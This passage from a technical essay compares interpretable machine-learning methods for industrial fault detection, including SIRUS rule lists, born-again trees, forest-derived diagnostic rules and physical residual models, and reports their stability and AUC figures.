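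The scores need careful handling because averaging the rules narrows their range. An item on the risky side of all six rules scores only 16.5%, and one on the safe side of all six scores 4.6%. With the usual threshold of 50%, the detector would never raise an alarm. An AUC of 0.70 would also be too low for a protective function, whichever model produced it.

Bénard and colleagues then compared several methods on 19 public datasets, many of them from medicine and finance. They measured stability as the share of rules that two models had in common when each was trained with a different tenth of the data left out. The table gives their average results.

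| Method | Number of rules | Stability | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | | | 0.91 |
| RuleFit (weighted rules from boosted trees) | 23 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Bayesian rule list (18 datasets) | 6 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Single pruned tree | 9 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

SIRUS recovered more than half of the accuracy that a single tree loses compared with a forest, and its rules were much more stable than the tree's. SIRUS and the forest both had an AUC of 0.90 on two sets of heart data, but on sonar echoes, which are closer to vibration data than medical records are, SIRUS had 0.80 and the forest 0.93.

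The stability figures are also somewhat optimistic for a plant, because any two of the models shared eight ninths of their training rows. Models trained on two different groups of machines would probably have fewer rules in common. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends the method to predicting numbers, such as the remaining life of a part, and again reports shorter and more stable lists than other rule methods, with comparable accuracy.

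### One tree that copies a forest

SIRUS replaces the forest with a simpler model that sometimes disagrees with it. A born-again tree instead makes exactly the same decision as the forest for every possible input. The two-tree forest for bearings in the previous section can be rewritten as a tree with five leaves:

- At 60 degrees or below, raise no alarm.
- Between 60 and 80 degrees, raise an alarm if vibration is above 5.
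- Above 80 degrees, raise an alarm if vibration is above 2.

The new tree reproduces the alarms but not the scores behind them. It is much easier to inspect than the forest, since anyone reading it can see that a very hot bearing with little vibration sets off no alarm.

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. The algorithm collects every cut-off in the forest and uses them to divide the inputs into cells within which the vote cannot change. The bearing forest has two features with two cut-offs each, which gives nine cells. The algorithm then works out the smallest tree for each block of cells from the smallest trees for smaller blocks, storing each result so that it solves each block only once. With nine cut-offs on each of 36 features, there would be 10^36 cells. Vidal and colleagues proved that the problem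 is NP-hard, and in their tests the running time grew exponentially with the number of features.

The tests of the algorithm used six datasets with at most 17 features, and forests of only ten trees with a maximum depth of 3. The table gives the number of leaves.

| Dataset | Forest | Born-again tree of least depth | After pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 |
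| Pulsars | 43 | 20 | 13 |
| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 33 |

Minimizing the number of leaves instead of the depth cut the average from 567 leaves to 227. That is still more than four times as many as in the forest, because a single tree has to represent explicitly the combinations that the forest handles by voting.

Most of those leaves cover inputs that never occurred in training. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every split that had no training rows on one side, which reduced the average to 33 leaves. Average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 80.3%. But the pruned tree no longer always matches the forest on unfamiliar inputs, so engineers must repeat for the pruned tree any proof they made about the forest, which takes little effort with 33 leaves.

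A faster version of the algorithm does not look for the smallest tree but still copies the forest exactly. It handled a dataset with 50 features in under a minute. None of these tests involved a forest of several hundred deep trees, and an exact copy of one would probably be far too large to read.

Other conversions lose the rules that make a tree readable. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (Rodríguez-Salas, 2025) turns each branch of a tree ensemble into one unit of a neural network. The resulting network matched or beat XGBoost on most of 28 datasets. It records which features belong to each branch but discards the cut-offs, so a technician could learn that an alarm involved temperature and vibration, but not that the temperature limit was 80 degrees.

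### Diagnostic rules for a hydraulic rig

Some plants already use written rules to diagnose faults, and a forest can supply new ones. Mallak and Fathi's *A Hybrid Approach* starts from an earlier method in which experts described how symptoms relate to faults, and software turned those descriptions into diagnostic graphs. The graphs applied only to the system the experts had described, and they could not learn from wrong diagnoses.

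Mallak and Fathi replace the experts' graphs with ones generated by a random forest. They train the forest on sensor readings, choose its settings by random search with three-fold cross-validation, and draw diagnostic graphs from its trees. Software then translates the graphs into if-else statements or database queries, which other parts of a distributed system can run without storing the training data. They demonstrate the rule extraction on a hydraulic test rig. The system retunes the forest as new readings arrive, so the rules can change as the machine does.

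Rules taken from a random forest fit well into existing plant software, and a technician can read any single rule. But each rule comes from a path through one tree, which casts only one of the forest's votes, so the rule may be less accurate than the forest and needs its own test. If the rules are updated automatically after an assessor has approved them, somebody must also check the new set before it takes over a protective function. Mallak and Fathi list unforeseen faults as a weakness of hand-written models, and a forest trained on labelled faults has the same weakness.

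### Limits and physical models

Many plants already have fixed limits and physical models, both of which are readable detectors. Fixed limits need no labelled faults, and operators understand them at once. They worked well on the helicopter data, but each limit applies to one quantity and does not change with the circumstances.

A physical model takes the circumstances into account. Suppose a healthy bearing under normal load runs 40 degrees above the surrounding air.

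| Day | Air | Expected | Measured | Residual | Limit of 75 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer, healthy bearing | 38 | 78 | 79 | 1 | False alarm |
| Winter, damaged bearing | 2 | 42 | 62 | 20 | Missed fault |

An alarm on a residual above 10 degrees gets both days right. It should also work on a day colder than any in the records, as long as the physics still holds, whereas a forest would give the same output it gives at the edge of its training data. However, someone has to build the model and keep it accurate, because, as Mallak and Fathi point out, the quality of the diagnosis depends entirely on the model's accuracy. A worn pump or a new lubricant can shift the expected temperature and cause false alarms.

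An engineer can easily combine the two approaches by giving the residual to a forest or an EBM as one more feature. A good residual may show faults so clearly that a single limit on it is enough to detect them, in which case the learned model adds only complexity.

### Recent results on fault data

On Scania's truck data, the EBM, the forest and a linear model had nearly the same AUC, so choosing a readable model there would not measurably reduce it. Linear discriminant analysis did about as well as the forest in Yang and Wang's tests, and so did a single tree in tests by Odyurt and colleagues. In tests by Knap and colleagues, logistic regression beat the forest on new bearings but did much worse at a new speed. These results suggest that an engineer should expect only a small gap between a readable model and a forest when the features are good, but should measure it for each change in conditions.

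### Baseline for accuracy, standard for readability

The best argument for keeping the forest is that it finds combinations of features without anyone having to specify them, and the software-defect and aerofoil results show that these combinations can matter. Its reputation for needing little tuning is less well supported. In TabArena, tuning alone raised the forest's score by 150 points, and on the coal-mine data tuning raised the AUC from 0.747 to 0.767. An untuned EBM did as well as the best forest, but took about five seconds to train per 1,000 rows, compared with less than half a second for an untuned forest.

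The forest is also a stable baseline. Breiman's procedure has hardly changed since 2001, and every common programming language has free software for it. Erickson and colleagues used the default forest's results to fill the gaps for models that could not run on every dataset, choosing it as a fast baseline that is "sufficiently but not unreasonably weak". There is little reason to use a deep network that cannot beat a forest on the same features, and one that does should still be compared with boosted trees.

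The forest is still not a suitable standard of interpretability. It looks transparent next to a network, because its trees consist of readable tests, but not next to six rules or a dozen curves. The comparison for readability should therefore start with the simplest model that might work, such as two limits, and move to rules, then an EBM and finally a forest only if each step catches more faults at the same false alarm rate.

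If the forest clearly beats the EBM on new machines, the engineer can look for the combination of features that the EBM lacks. Adding it as a column may close the gap. If it does not, the people responsible for the plant can decide whether to accept the additional missed faults in exchange for a readable detector.
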